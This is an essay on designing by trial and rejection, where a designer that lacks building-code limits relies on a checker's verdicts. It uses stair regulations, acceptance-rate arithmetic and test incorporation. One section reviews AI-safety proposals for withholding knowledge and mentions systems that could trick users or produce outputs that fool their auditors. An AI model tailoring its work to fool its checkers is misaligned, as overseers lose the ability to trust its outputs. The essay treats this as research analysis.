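# Designing by trial and rejection: what it costs when the designer does not know the regulations

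## A designer without the rules and a checker that has them

Generate and test is a search method in which one part of a system proposes solutions and another part accepts or rejects them. In engineering, the first part is a designer, which may be a program, a neural network or a language model. The second is a checker, a separate program or a public office that has the rules. Most designers, including human ones, know some of the rules before they start, but a rule-blind designer starts with none in its program, training text or prompt. It finds out whether a design complies only when the checker accepts or rejects it.

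Suppose that a stair in an English house has to climb 2,600 mm from one floor to the next. The checker holds the limits for private stairs in the UK government's *Approved Document K* (2013), the official guidance on stairs, ramps and guarding. The height of each step (the rise) must lie between 150 and 220 mm, and its depth (the going) between 220 and 300 mm. The slope may not exceed 42 degrees, and twice the rise plus the going should normally come to between 550 and 700 mm. The designer has none of these numbers, so the exchange might run like this:

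1. The designer proposes 11 equal steps. Each rises 236 mm, which is too tall, and the checker rejects the stair.
2. The designer proposes 12 steps with a rise of 217 mm and a going of 220 mm. Both figures fall inside their ranges, but the slope comes to 44.6 degrees. The checker rejects the stair again.
3. The designer keeps the 12 steps and deepens the going to 250 mm. The slope drops to 40.9 degrees, twice the rise plus the going comes to 683 mm, and the checker accepts.

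The second rejection happens because the limits interact. Bath and North East Somerset Council tells householders in *Stairs and guarding* that the slope limit prevents them from combining the smallest going with the largest rise. A designer given the permitted ranges for rise and going, and picking at random within them, would still fail the checks on slope and sum about one time in six.

In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, the computer scientists Bennett and Dietterich strictly defined the pure form of the method, which they called "naive". A single generator feeds candidates to a single test, and every candidate could be a complete solution. The generator contains only the knowledge needed to produce members of some search space, and the test contains only the knowledge needed to recognise a solution. Bennett and Dietterich deliberately kept communication between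 the two to a minimum, since a richer channel would let knowledge pass from one to the other. Their standard example is a thief trying to open a combination safe, where the thief turning the dial is the generator and the safe is the test.

A designer that doesn't know the regulations is usually much better off than that person. It may know timber, loads and cost very well, and lack only the part of the test that regulators wrote.

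### Physics, factory rules and public law

A regulatory constraint is a mandatory condition that someone other than the designer places on a class of designs. A design that breaks the constraint cannot go ahead, however well it would work.

Physical limits are different, because nobody set them. A tread that is too thin breaks in Nebraska as it does in England, and a designer with a good simulator can find that out without reading anything. A manufacturer's technical rules lie somewhere between physics and law. For example, a chip factory tells its customers how close together two wires may run. That distance depends on how the factory's equipment behaves and on the safety margin it chooses, so another factory's number may differ. Factory rules bind customers through a contract, while public law is backed by the power of a state or city, and its numbers can depend on history and local politics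 as much as on the thing they regulate. Both count as regulatory constraints.

Riser heights show how far a legal number can drift from any physical one. The International Residential Code, a model code that American states and cities adopt and amend, caps the riser at 7¾ inches (196 mm), the figure in the City of Boise's *IRC Code Handout* (2022). South Carolina has the same cap in its state regulations but lets masonry stairs go to 8 inches (203 mm). Grand Island, Nebraska, in its amendment to the *IRC*, allows 8 inches for every stair. If a designer now splits the same 2,600 mm climb into 13 steps of 200 mm, the verdict on the rise depends on the address and on who will use the stair:

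| Stair | Maximum rise | Verdict on a 200 mm step |
|---|---|---|
| England, private | 220 mm | Accept |
| England, general access | 170 mm | Reject |
| Boise | 196 mm | Reject |
| South Carolina, timber | 196 mm | Reject |
| South Carolina, masonry | 203 mm | Accept |
| Grand Island | 203 mm | Accept |

People's legs are much the same in Boise and Grand Island, so a designer could not learn from any simulation of timber or walking that the regulatory limit is 196 mm in one city and 203 mm in the other. Someone has to supply the number, or the designer has to find it by having designs rejected.

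Not every legal rule sets a number, though. In England, the binding requirement is only that stairs be safe for people moving between levels. The figures are guidance on what normally satisfies it, and a builder can agree another solution with the local building control body. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members have a general commitment to base technical regulations on performance rather than design wherever appropriate. A performance rule gives a designer who knows engineering but not the regulations a better chance of complying unaided. It also makes the checker harder to automate, because somebody has to judge what "safe" means for an unusual stair.

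### Where a rule can sit

Whether a designer "has" a rule depends on where in the system the rule is. There are five main places:

| Place | What it looks like for the stair | Built-in knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model's training data included building codes | Yes |
| Prompt | A user types the 220 mm limit into the request | Yes |
| Designer's program | A programmer restricts the rise to 150–220 mm | Yes |
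| Mask or legaliser | A separate filter or correcting program deals with tall steps | No |
| Checker only | The designer submits a stair and gets a verdict | No |

A mask removes forbidden next steps from the designer's options while it is producing a design. A legaliser takes a proposed design and adjusts it until it complies. In both cases the system contains the rule but the designer does not, so neither counts as built-in knowledge. This distinction matters to anyone interested in what the designer knows, but not to someone who cares only about how much effort goes into rejected designs.

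Some designers are hard to classify as rule-blind or not. A designer trained only on finished, approved buildings counts as rule-blind because nobody supplied the rules. But almost every stair in its training data complies with them, so it is rule-blind in a weaker sense than a designer that learned from physics alone. A designer that starts out rule-blind and then trains on thousands of rejections is even harder to classify, because any knowledge of the rules it ends up with is learned rather than built in. An off-the-shelf language model is probably not rule-blind at all, since building codes and city handouts are on public websites of the kind that developers collect for training.

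### Why anyone would withhold the rules

One reason is engineering convenience. Bennett and Dietterich point out that a naive generate-and-test procedure is very general: if the generator is broad enough, a new problem requires only a new test. Moving knowledge from the test into the generator makes the search more efficient but somewhat less flexible. A firm whose stair designer doesn't know the rules could move from Boise to Grand Island by changing only the checker. It would also have less to update when the rules change. Grand Island's riser amendment alone lists four ordinances between 2005 and 2018. In England, the Building Safety Regulator has had a duty since April 2023 to keep building standards under review, according to the UK government page *Protection from falling, collision and impact*.

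The more unusual reason comes from research on AI safety, where several authors have proposed building powerful technical systems that know as little as possible about people. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls one version "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure that it was not reasoning about anything else. A model without detailed knowledge of human behaviour should be much less able to trick its users. Hubinger does not think this restriction is enough by itself, because a model that reasons only about technical problems might still build other models that reason about more than that.

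In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) make the fuller case against modelling people. They imagine an advanced AI system that designs mass transit for a new city. Its makers run it on invented data and like the results. If the system knows a lot about people, the plan may look good because the system has learned what people approve of. The makers' approval is better evidence that the plan is good if the system knows only about transit. They compare this to an exam, where a student who has worked through past papers can score well without understanding the subject.

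The same reasoning applies to a building code, though with less force. A designer that has never seen the code and passes anyway has not tailored its stair to gaps in the checker. But where passing is itself the legal requirement, a stair that only just clears the limit complies. Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that withholding knowledge does not fully protect the audit, because people who reject flawed outputs and then modify the system gradually select for outputs that fool them. This pressure matters for any system built on rejections, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect it to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges.

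Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, had already worked out a method for controlling what a problem-solver knows. He assumed a hard case in which AI systems could rapidly improve AI systems, nobody could see inside them, and no full solution for controlling them was ready. In his proposal, developers first have the AI produce the most compact system that can still learn in general ("MDL" stands for minimum description length). They then teach copies of this nearly empty learner from narrow, audited curricula. He calls this knowledge metering. Developers can also restart the system from a saved state after each task so that it does not accumulate information across tasks.

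The method relies on much knowledge being contingent, meaning that a learner cannot work it out from general principles. For example, Drexler says that a system with no language data cannot guess whether it needs a Chinese, English or Klingon dictionary. He expects a minimal learner to retain only knowledge of the kind found in the formal sciences, such as mathematics and logic. His table of disciplines puts law among the professions instead. Architecture and engineering are also in that group, and a design system would have to learn those two from its curriculum.

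His appendix sketches an engineering system similar to the stair example. Design generators propose candidates, and separate evaluators score them against physical constraints, criteria and performance metrics. Another module handles communication with the user and gives the rest of the system an essentially physical description of the task. Drexler does not say where a building code would go, but the evaluators are the natural place. The generators can also draw on a catalogue of successful designs, which he likens to a growing set of provisional if-then rules. If the evaluators enforced a code, the catalogue would fill up with compliant designs, and the generators would get some of the code's content from them.

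Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, again puts "iterative generate-and-test" at the core of design. He also gives the general principle behind knowledge metering: information absent from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will be absent from its outputs, apart from what the system can infer. A rejection is an input during use, so a designer that receives verdicts and remembers them gains some information about the rules, even if each verdict carries very little.

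The same report weakens the case for withholding knowledge. Drexler argues that a system can be kept to a narrow task without limiting what it knows. His example is machine translation, where systems learn from text about everything and still only translate. If the same holds for design, a system that designs stairs could learn every building code and still only design stairs. The general safety argument for withholding knowledge would then be much weaker, though the convenience argument and the worry about independent audits would still apply.

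### What a regulation gives away

If a developer wants a designer to know little about people and institutions, a building code is an awkward document to provide, because it also describes how the rules are enforced. The first chapter of the *2021 International Building Code* (2021), another American model code, covers the authority and duties of the code official, the rights of designers, contractors and owners, and due process in enforcement. Baltimore City's *Scope and Administration* has headings for permits, fees, inspections, judicial review, violations and stop-work orders. A reader learns that officials can halt construction and that an owner can challenge them.

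The technical tables show less of the reasoning behind the rules, but they show some. England allows a 220 mm rise on a private stair but only 170 mm on a general access stair. *Approved Document K* explains such differences on the grounds that visitors to a public building may not know it well and there may be more of them. South Carolina limits the gap between open treads so that a 4-inch sphere cannot pass through, presumably to protect small children.

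How much this matters depends on how the rule is given to the designer. A developer could leave out the officials and the reasons and supply only an inequality, such as a rise no greater than 220 mm. That reveals almost nothing about institutions, and a chip factory's spacing rule reveals even less. The safety case for withholding the rules is therefore strongest when the alternative is handing over whole legal texts, and quite weak when the alternative is a list of geometric limits. Keeping the designer completely ignorant of people and their institutions may be impossible anyway. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even apparently neutral tasks reveal some information about the people who set them, and a staircase is sized for human legs.

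### The argument to be tested

Against all these reasons for withholding the rules stands a simple economic argument. Rejections waste search, wasted search costs money, and developers who compete on cost will therefore give the designer the rules. It sounds nearly obvious, but it depends on several premises that could each turn out false:

- **The checker rejects a large share of a blind designer's proposals.** The relevant figure is the acceptance rate, the share of candidates that pass. It may be tolerable for a stair with four limits and hopeless for a chip layout that has to satisfy its rules in thousands of places.
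- **A rejected attempt is expensive.** A program that checks a stair in a millisecond and a public office that takes weeks impose very different costs for the same number of failures.
- **No cheaper remedy exists.** Masks, legalisers and more informative rejections might remove most of the waste while the rules stay outside the designer.
- **A designer that has the rules follows them.** If it still breaks them often, handing them over saves little.
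- **Cost decides the matter.** Developers might accept some waste for the sake of portability or safety, and Hubinger himself has doubts about how competitive a system confined to technical problems would be.

Training the designer on the checker's rejections could also undermine the argument. If the designer learns the rules from enough verdicts, it will produce fewer rejected designs without its developers ever giving it the rules. But it would then have some of the knowledge they meant to withhold.

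## How many attempts are needed and what each one costs

Suppose that each of a designer's candidates passes the checker with probability p, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The first attempt always happens. If it fails, which has probability 1 − p, the designer is back where it started. So the average number of attempts N, counting the successful one, satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, and therefore

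N = 1/p

In *An Efficient and Uniform CSP Solution Generator Generator*, Ziat and Pépin give the same law for rejection sampling, which draws candidates at random and throws away those that fail.

For the private stair in England, a designer that picks the rise at random between 100 and 300 mm and the going between 150 and 400 mm will satisfy all the limits about 9% of the time, so it needs about 11 attempts on average. After 11 attempts there is still a one-in-three chance that it has not produced an acceptable design, and a developer who wants to be 95% sure of getting one has to allow for 31 attempts.

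If generating a candidate costs g and checking it costs c, each attempt costs g + c whether it passes or not. The expected cost per accepted design is then

(g + c)/p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this formula to language models, without a separate term for checking. It divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that the attempt is correct, so the cost is infinite for a model that never succeeds. The cost would also be infinite for a designer in Boise that always makes steps 200 mm high, because its stairs would never be accepted there.

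Current AI agents can often generate attempts at low cost. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a 2026 benchmark of business tasks, ran each of 507 tasks 20 times per model. The models with the best trade-offs between price and success rate cost between $0.13 and $0.48 per successful attempt, including the money spent on failures. Designing a building or a chip block would presumably take an agent much longer than these business tasks, so the figures are only a rough guide.

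### Many rules

The stair has four limits. If a design has to satisfy k independent rules and meets each with probability s, then p is s multiplied by itself k times:

| Rules | Chance of meeting each | Acceptance rate p | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 0.077 | 13 |
| 500 | 95% | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 140 billion |
| 500 | 99% | 0.0066 | 152 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 0.61 | 1.6 |

A designer with a 95% chance of satisfying each rule can practically work by trial and rejection when there are 50 rules, but not when there are 500. The number of attempts needed depends on the average number of violations per design, which is 2.5 in the first row and 25 in the second. As long as violations are independent and individually rare, each additional expected violation per design multiplies the number of attempts by about 2.7.

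Real rules vary in difficulty, and a few hard ones can account for most of the failures. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists how often GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, followed each of 15 simple writing instructions when given one at a time. It always included a title but hit a specific character count only 62% of the time. Multiplying all 15 rates gives an acceptance rate of about 20%. Without the three hardest instructions, which all involve counting characters or sentences, the rate would be 53%. A developer who wants to reveal as little as possible might therefore get much of the benefit by supplying only the few hardest rules.

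Independence is also a strong assumption. Suppose the 500 rules fall into 50 groups of ten, and the ten rules in each group depend on the same feature, so they pass or fail together. The designer then faces only 50 separate risks, and with a 95% chance of passing each, it needs 13 attempts instead of 140 billion. Chip layouts probably have a lot of this correlation, since a designer that uses the same wire spacing throughout will either satisfy the spacing rules everywhere or break them everywhere.

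Rules can also be negatively correlated, so that designs that satisfy one are more likely to violate another. Deepening a stair's going, for example, reduces its slope but increases the sum of twice the rise plus the going, so a change that fixes one violation can cause another. If no design satisfies both rules, p is zero. The pass rates of individual rules therefore don't determine p. For 500 rules with a 95% pass rate each, p could be anything from 0 to 0.95.

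Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured this kind of correlation in language models. She gave 15 models short writing tasks with up to 12 constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and checked every constraint with a program. With eight constraints, the models met each one 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. Failures were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.07 between two constraints. The clearest exceptions were constraints that depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences, where one error broke several constraints at once.

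But 41% to the eighth power is under 0.1%, far below 5.7%. Most of the gap probably comes from averaging over very different models. Their overall pass rates per constraint ranged from 16% to 80%, and the strongest models presumably produced most of the complete successes. Raising an average pass rate to a power can be badly misleading when the designers or tasks differ.

The same problem affects 1/p itself. Suppose half of a firm's sites are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are awkward, with p = 0.01. The average acceptance rate is about 0.26, so 1/p gives about four attempts per site. The true average is 51, because the awkward sites need 100 attempts each on average. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if enough problems are very hard, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls only as a power of k. If that power is one half, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes a hundred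 times as many attempts.

A designer may also keep making the same mistake. When Vasileva let three models try each task five times, their success rates rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, where independent attempts would have added 51 to 54. The five texts were almost always different, but they tended to fail in the same way. For a designer who doesn't know the rules and has firm habits, 1/p is probably too low an estimate of the number of attempts needed.

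### Redoing only the parts that fail

So far, a single violation has meant rejecting the whole design. If the checker can judge parts separately, the designer can keep the parts that pass and redo only the others. Suppose a design has 500 parts with one rule each, and each attempt at a part passes 95% of the time. A part then needs 1/0.95 attempts on average, so the whole design needs about 526 attempts at single parts. Redoing the whole design after any violation would take about 140 billion attempts, each covering all 500 parts.

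The designer can also submit all its failed parts together. About 25 fail in the first round and one or two in the second, so three rounds are usually enough. If each round takes a long time but can cover many parts, the number of rounds matters more than the number of attempts at individual parts.

According to Ziat and Pépin, if two groups of constraints share no variables and pass with probabilities P₁ and P₂, sampling them separately takes about 1/P₁ + 1/P₂ attempts, while sampling them together takes 1/(P₁P₂). If both probabilities are 1%, separate sampling takes about 200 attempts and joint sampling takes 10,000.

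Most designs don't divide so neatly, because neighbouring parts share walls or wires. Moderate local overlap turns out to be manageable. Moser and Tardos (2009), in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma*, analysed a very simple repair procedure:

1. Choose every variable in the design at random.
2. Find any broken rule, and choose new random values for only the variables it depends on.
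3. Repeat until no rule is broken.

*The Lovász Local Lemma* (Sason, 2026) gives a simple condition under which the procedure finishes with probability 1. Let q be the largest chance that a random design breaks any particular rule, and let d be the largest number of other rules that share a variable with any one rule. The condition is e × q × (d + 1) ≤ 1, where e is about 2.718. When it holds, the average number of redraws is at most the number of rules divided by d.

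For 500 rules that each fail 5% of the time, the condition allows each rule to overlap with up to six others, and the procedure then needs at most 83 redraws on average. If each rule fails 1% of the time, it can overlap with up to 35 others. Beyond these limits the procedure may still work, but this guarantee no longer applies.

Moser and Tardos assume that the algorithm knows which variables each rule depends on. This is more information than a bare verdict gives, though much less than the rule itself, and a program between the designer and the checker could store it. Their proof also needs variables that can be redrawn independently. This suits a random sampler better than a skilled designer, whose choices about one room usually depend on the room next to it.

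Rules that tie distant parts of a design together are the main obstacle. The length of an escape route depends on every room and corridor along it, so moving one door can lengthen the route for a whole floor. A chip factory may limit the share of an area that metal can cover, so every wire in that area counts towards the same total. If a rule depends on all 500 parts, redoing the variables it depends on means redoing the whole design, including the parts that had already passed.

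The amount of extra work depends on how often designs fail such global rules. Suppose a designer gets all 500 parts right, then checks the global rules, and starts again if the design fails any of them. If there is one global rule and designs pass it half the time, the work doubles to about 1,050 part-attempts. If there are ten independent rules, each passed half the time, the work is multiplied by about a thousand.

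It helps to settle the corridors first, because the rooms share them. Once the corridors are fixed and the escape routes comply, the designer can work on each room separately, as long as it leaves the doors alone. Ziat and Pépin's program does something similar automatically. It finds constraints that link two otherwise separate groups of variables and works on those first, which splits the problem into independent pieces. But the program has to read the constraints to find these links, and a designer that doesn't know the regulations can't do that.

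### Feasible fractions and the death penalty

Researchers in optimisation have long measured something close to p, called the feasible ratio. It is the volume of the region that satisfies the constraints divided by the volume of the whole search space. They usually estimate it by drawing a very large number of random points and counting how many comply.

*Helper and Equivalent Objectives* (2019) reports the fraction of random points that satisfy the constraints in each of a standard set of test problems from 2006. The nonzero fractions range from 99.997% down to 0.0003%, and ten of the first 21 problems are listed at 0.0000%. Some of those zeros come from constraints that require exact equality, which a random point almost never satisfies. The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The problem with the highest fraction has 20 variables, while one with only two variables has a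 fraction of 0.0066%, or about one point in 15,000.

These fractions come from mathematical test problems and show what happens when a designer knows nothing and picks points at random. A designer who understands structures or circuits would do much better, so the fractions don't predict the acceptance rate of a competent engineer who lacks only the building code.

Evolutionary optimisation is more directed than random sampling because it keeps a population of candidates, mixes and alters them, and favours the better ones. But the usual ways of altering candidates take no account of constraints, as *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution* (2019) points out, so the method can waste much effort. *The importance of being constrained* (2022) cites work in which highly competitive versions of one evolutionary method generated up to 93% infeasible points on the harder test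 functions, where the only constraints were the permitted ranges of the variables. At that rate, the method generates about 14 candidates for each usable one.

The simplest way to handle an infeasible candidate is to discard it, which the field calls the death penalty. This needs only a pass or a fail from the checker, so it is the natural method for a designer who does not know the regulations. Its weakness is that it scores all failed designs the same, so a stair that misses the limit by 1 mm looks as bad as one that misses by 100 mm. *A novel metaheuristic method for solving constrained engineering optimization problems* (2017) compares the infeasible region to a plateau, where the search has no slope to follow. *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (2016) calls the method lengthy and warns of a high risk that the search will stagnate.

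The main alternatives keep some failed candidates and learn from them. A penalty function lowers a candidate's score instead of removing it. *Tackling Unit Commitment and Load Dispatch Problems Considering All Constraints* (2019), which deals with scheduling power plants, describes penalties that start out lenient and become stricter as the search goes on. Another approach, which *Variable Functioning and Its Application to Large Scale Steel Frame Design Optimization* (2022) applies to steel frames, uses three rules that Deb proposed in 2000:

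- If two designs both comply, prefer the one that performs better.
- If only one complies, prefer that one.
- If neither complies, prefer the one with the smaller total violation.

The third rule guides the search even before any design has passed. But it requires the checker to report the size of the violation, and many checkers report only that a violation exists.

Failed designs can also be repaired. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) notes that repair can be straightforward where expert knowledge is available but is sometimes as difficult as the original problem. Alternatively, the search program can build a statistical model of the constraints from earlier results and use it to choose the next candidate. *Fast and Accurate Bayesian Optimization with Pre-trained Transformers for Constrained Engineering Problems* (2024) compared this approach with a penalty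 method when the number of evaluations was limited. On a hard problem with ten variables, the penalty method found a compliant design in 32% of runs, while modelling the constraints found one in 86%. On most of the test problems, though, every method found a compliant design.

### A tenth of a second or three weeks

Suppose a program takes a tenth of a second to check a design and a public office takes three weeks (real review times vary a lot). Thirteen attempts would take 1.3 seconds with the program and 39 weeks with the office. For 152 attempts, the times would be about 15 seconds and almost nine years. Checking 140 billion designs would take the program over 400 years, although running many copies at once could shorten this.

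The price of a check also affects which designer is worth using. Compare a cheap designer, at $0.10 per candidate and p = 0.077, with one that costs ten times as much and passes twice as often. If checking is nearly free, the cheap designer costs less per accepted design, at $1.30 against $6.50. The expensive one costs less if each check takes $2,000 in fees and delay, at about $13,000 against $26,000. When c is large, the choice between designers depends almost entirely on p.

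Supplying the rules is one way to raise p. Say that it raises the acceptance rate from p₀ to p₁ and changes the cost of a candidate from g₀ to g₁, perhaps because the prompt is longer. Over n designs, it pays if

n × [(g₀ + c)/p₀ − (g₁ + c)/p₁] > F + U

where F is the cost of putting the rules into a form that the designer can use, and U is the cost of keeping them up to date.

Suppose F + U is $50,000, supplying the rules raises p from 0.077 to 0.9, and a candidate costs $0.10 with or without them. If a check costs a tenth of a cent, supplying the rules saves about $1.20 per design, and the firm has to produce roughly 42,000 designs to break even. If a check costs $2,000, the firm breaks even on the third design. These figures are invented, but changing them moderately wouldn't close the gap between 42,000 designs and three.

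Two things could change the result considerably. First, n counts only designs under the same rules, so a firm that builds one house in each of 50 cities may have to pay for each city's amendments separately. Second, someone has to write and update the checker's rules anyway, so F + U should include only the extra cost of giving them to the designer. If both can use the same file, that extra cost could be close to zero.

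Third, p₁ may be low. The models Vasileva tested had every constraint in the prompt, but once there were three constraints, 12 of the 15 models met them all less than half the time. The strongest, GPT-5.5, stayed above half until the seventh constraint was added. Some failures happened because models ran out of room to answer, and newer models may well do better. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a designer with the rules will pass on its first attempt.

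Ziat and Pépin found a break-even point of this kind in software testing, where programmers need random inputs that satisfy certain conditions. They compared rejection sampling with a generator that gradually builds in the constraints. In two seconds, rejection produced about 1.1 million sorted lists of four numbers, and the generator produced 620,000. For lists of eight, rejection produced about 2,200 and the generator 77,000. For lists of twelve, rejection produced none and the generator 12,000. Ziat and Pépin argue that building in the constraints may not be worth the initial work if a generator will run only a few times, so theirs builds in more of them the more it is used.

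### Falling AI prices

The cost of generating candidates is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline for a given level of performance slows to just under fivefold a year two years after it is first reached.

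The rate of decline also differs between tasks. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), Erol and colleagues' measure, which includes the cost of failed attempts, fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold on another.

All of this lowers g but not c. A checking program gets cheaper only as fast as ordinary computing does, which Roodman and Bye find is much slower, and the cost of a building official's time doesn't follow AI prices. In the example above, when checks are nearly free, a 13-fold fall in g cuts the blind designer's cost per accepted design from $1.31 to about 11 cents. The firm would then need about 480,000 designs to justify spending $50,000 on the rules. With a $2,000 check, the same fall saves a little over a dollar out of $26,000. Cheaper AI therefore makes it easier to justify leaving the rules out where a fast program does the checking, but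 makes almost no difference where an office does it. It could also reduce the cost of translating a building code into usable rules, which would make including them easier to justify.

Falling prices also do little for a designer that has to satisfy hundreds of independent rules at once. With 500 rules, raising the chance of satisfying each one from 95% to 99% cuts the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 900 million. The price of a candidate would have to fall 13-fold every year for eight years to save about as much.

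## What a rejection tells the designer

The formula 1/p assumes that the designer learns nothing from its rejections. A designer with any memory learns something, but a bare pass or fail usually contains very little information. If a share p of candidates pass, one verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For the random stair in England, where p is about 0.09, this comes to 0.44 bits. At p = 0.001 it is only about 0.011 bits, and most of that comes from the rare acceptance, which is worth about 10 bits. A rejection, which the designer had every reason to expect, is worth 0.0014 bits.

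The checker can make each rejection more useful by reporting what went wrong, but a more detailed report also reveals more of the rules.

### Moving the test into the generator

In 1986, Bennett and Dietterich proposed a general account of how a problem-solver uses such information. They called it test incorporation, which means moving information from the test into the generator so that the candidates it produces already satisfy part of the test. Their paper *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving* gives the example of a program that searches a family database for pairs of full brothers. Two people x and y are full brothers if they are different people, are both male, and share two different parents, m and f. The naive program proposes every possible combination of four people and tests each one.

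Suppose that the database holds 1,000 people, half of them male. Everyone has two recorded parents (ignoring the oldest generation), and every parent has three children. Each change to the generator then reduces the number of combinations left to test:

| Change to the generator | Combinations to test |
|---|---|
| None: propose any four people | 1 trillion |
| Propose only males as x | 500 billion |
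| Look up x's parents and propose only them as f | 1 billion |
| Do the same for m | 2 million |
| Pair each parent only with parents already found, so that m and f differ | 500,000 |
| Look up f's children and propose only them as y | 1,500 |

The test must still check that y is male, that m is also y's parent, and that x and y are different people. Dietterich and Bennett point out that the process is incremental and that no step makes the search less efficient. A developer can therefore build in a few rules and leave the rest to the checker.

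For each step, the programmer has to see inside both the test and the generator to find a piece of the test that can move and a place in the generator where it fits. The thief at the combination safe can't find such a piece, because nothing shows which part of a wrong combination was wrong. The thief can only remember which combinations failed. For a safe with 1,000 combinations, that cuts the average number of attempts from 1,000 to about 500. A building designer would save less, since it would rarely propose exactly the same building twice. It is more likely to propose different buildings that fail for the same reason, as the texts in Vasileva's experiment did.

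The second condition can fail too. Dietterich and Bennett describe a reader of an electronic bulletin board who knows which messages are relevant but can't change the program that displays them, so they have to step through them all. Language models present a similar problem because nobody can insert a 220 mm limit into one by hand. The rule has to go into the prompt, the training or a separate filter.

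The game of guess-the-number falls between the safe and the fully readable test. A player looks for a number from 1 to 100 and hears "too high" or "too low" after each wrong guess. If 50 is too low, the player can rule out every number from 1 to 50. Seven guesses are always enough, whereas a player who hears only "wrong" needs about 50 on average. Dietterich and Bennett call this test partially factored because the answers reveal some of its structure.

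Their main example of early success is DENDRAL, an expert system that worked out the structure of organic molecules. Its core program, CONGEN, generated every molecular structure consistent with a given set of constraints. CONGEN typically produced millions of structures from a chemical formula alone, so DENDRAL first analysed the molecule's mass spectrum, a measurement of the fragments it breaks into, and extracted constraints that CONGEN could apply while generating structures.

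Not every rule is so easy to build into the generator. *Reformulating Constraints for Compilability and Efficiency*, by Tong, Braudaway and colleagues, describes a system that sorts rules automatically. It builds local rules into the generator and leaves global ones to a tester or to a program that patches finished candidates. The length of an escape route would count as global.

Bennett and Dietterich had hoped to derive every general search method by test incorporation, but hill climbing was an exception. A hill climber makes small changes and keeps the ones that improve the design. This works reliably only if the landscape has a single peak and no flat stretches. Whether it does depends on the generator and the test together, so neither one alone contains that information. When the test returns only pass or fail, the whole rejected region is flat, as it is under the death penalty.

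### Generators that never fail the test

Software testers now use test incorporation routinely. In property-based testing, a program generates thousands of random inputs and checks that a property holds for each. Often the property matters only for inputs that meet a precondition, such as being a binary search tree, in which every number to the left of a node is smaller than the node's own and every number to the right is larger. A tester can generate random trees and discard those that are out of order, but only one of the 3.6 million ways to place ten different numbers in a tree of a given shape is in order.

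*The Search for Constrained Random Generators* (Goldstein, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) shows the generator an expert would write instead, which keeps track of the range of numbers still allowed at each point in the tree. If it places 40 where anything from 1 to 100 is allowed, it fills the left branch with numbers from 1 to 39 and the right with numbers from 41 to 100. Every tree is valid, so the tester discards none.

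Writing such generators takes skill, and Goldstein and colleagues cite a study in which even experts saw it as a distraction from testing. Attempts to automate the job go back at least to *Automated Synthesis of Constrained Generators* (Braudaway and Tong, 1989). Goldstein and colleagues' program, Palamedes, starts from the code of the precondition and follows its logical structure. It turns an "or" into a random choice between two generators, and it can turn an "and" into a chain in which the second generator depends on the value the first one picked. It also produces a machine-checked proof that the generator can produce every valid input and no invalid ones. The proof does not cover how often each input appears, so a tester may still have to tune the generator to get a useful mix.

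Tools like Palamedes also restore some of the flexibility lost through test incorporation, because a developer can change the test and have the program rebuild the generator. If building codes existed in a suitable form, a firm moving from Boise to Grand Island could edit one file and rebuild its stair designer. However, Palamedes has to read the whole precondition and builds all of it into the generator. It therefore suits a developer who left the rules out for convenience, but not one who wants to keep them out of the designer.

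### What a violation report gives away

A violation report is a compromise between a bare verdict and the full text of the rules. Take the first English stair, with its 236 mm rise, and suppose that the checker can respond in more or less detail:

| Response | What the designer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Rejected | The stair breaks at least one rule |
| Rejected: rise | The rise is the problem |
| Rejected: rise too tall | The limit is below 236 mm |
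| Rejected: rise 16 mm too tall | The limit is 220 mm |

The last response reveals the exact limit. If the designer initially considered 128 whole-millimetre limits equally likely, that response would provide all 7 bits needed to identify the right one, while a yes-or-no answer can provide at most one bit. A checker that reports the size of each violation, as Deb's third rule requires, will usually reveal its thresholds.

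Keeping the reports short doesn't keep the thresholds secret for long, though. A designer that gets only bare verdicts can find a limit by bisection once it has a stair that passes. Suppose that it keeps the going at 250 mm and varies only the rise, ignoring the need to climb exactly 2,600 mm. At that going, the slope and sum limits happen to allow every rise from 150 to 225 mm, so the verdict depends on the rise limit alone. A rise of 150 mm passes and one of 225 mm fails. The designer then keeps trying the middle of the remaining range:

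1. Rises of 187, 206, 215 and 220 mm all pass.
2. Rises of 222 and 221 mm fail, so the limit is 220 mm to the nearest millimetre.

That takes six verdicts after the first two. The designer picks stairs that are about as likely to pass as to fail, so each of these verdicts carries close to one bit of information, nearly 90 times as much as an average verdict at p = 0.001.

Bisection requires a first acceptable design, which still takes 1/p attempts on average to find. The designer also has to know which quantities to hold constant. With a going of 220 mm instead of 250 mm, the same procedure would give a rise limit of 198 mm, because the stair would reach the slope limit before the rise limit. The designer could then predict the checker's verdicts on stairs with that going but be wrong about the rule.

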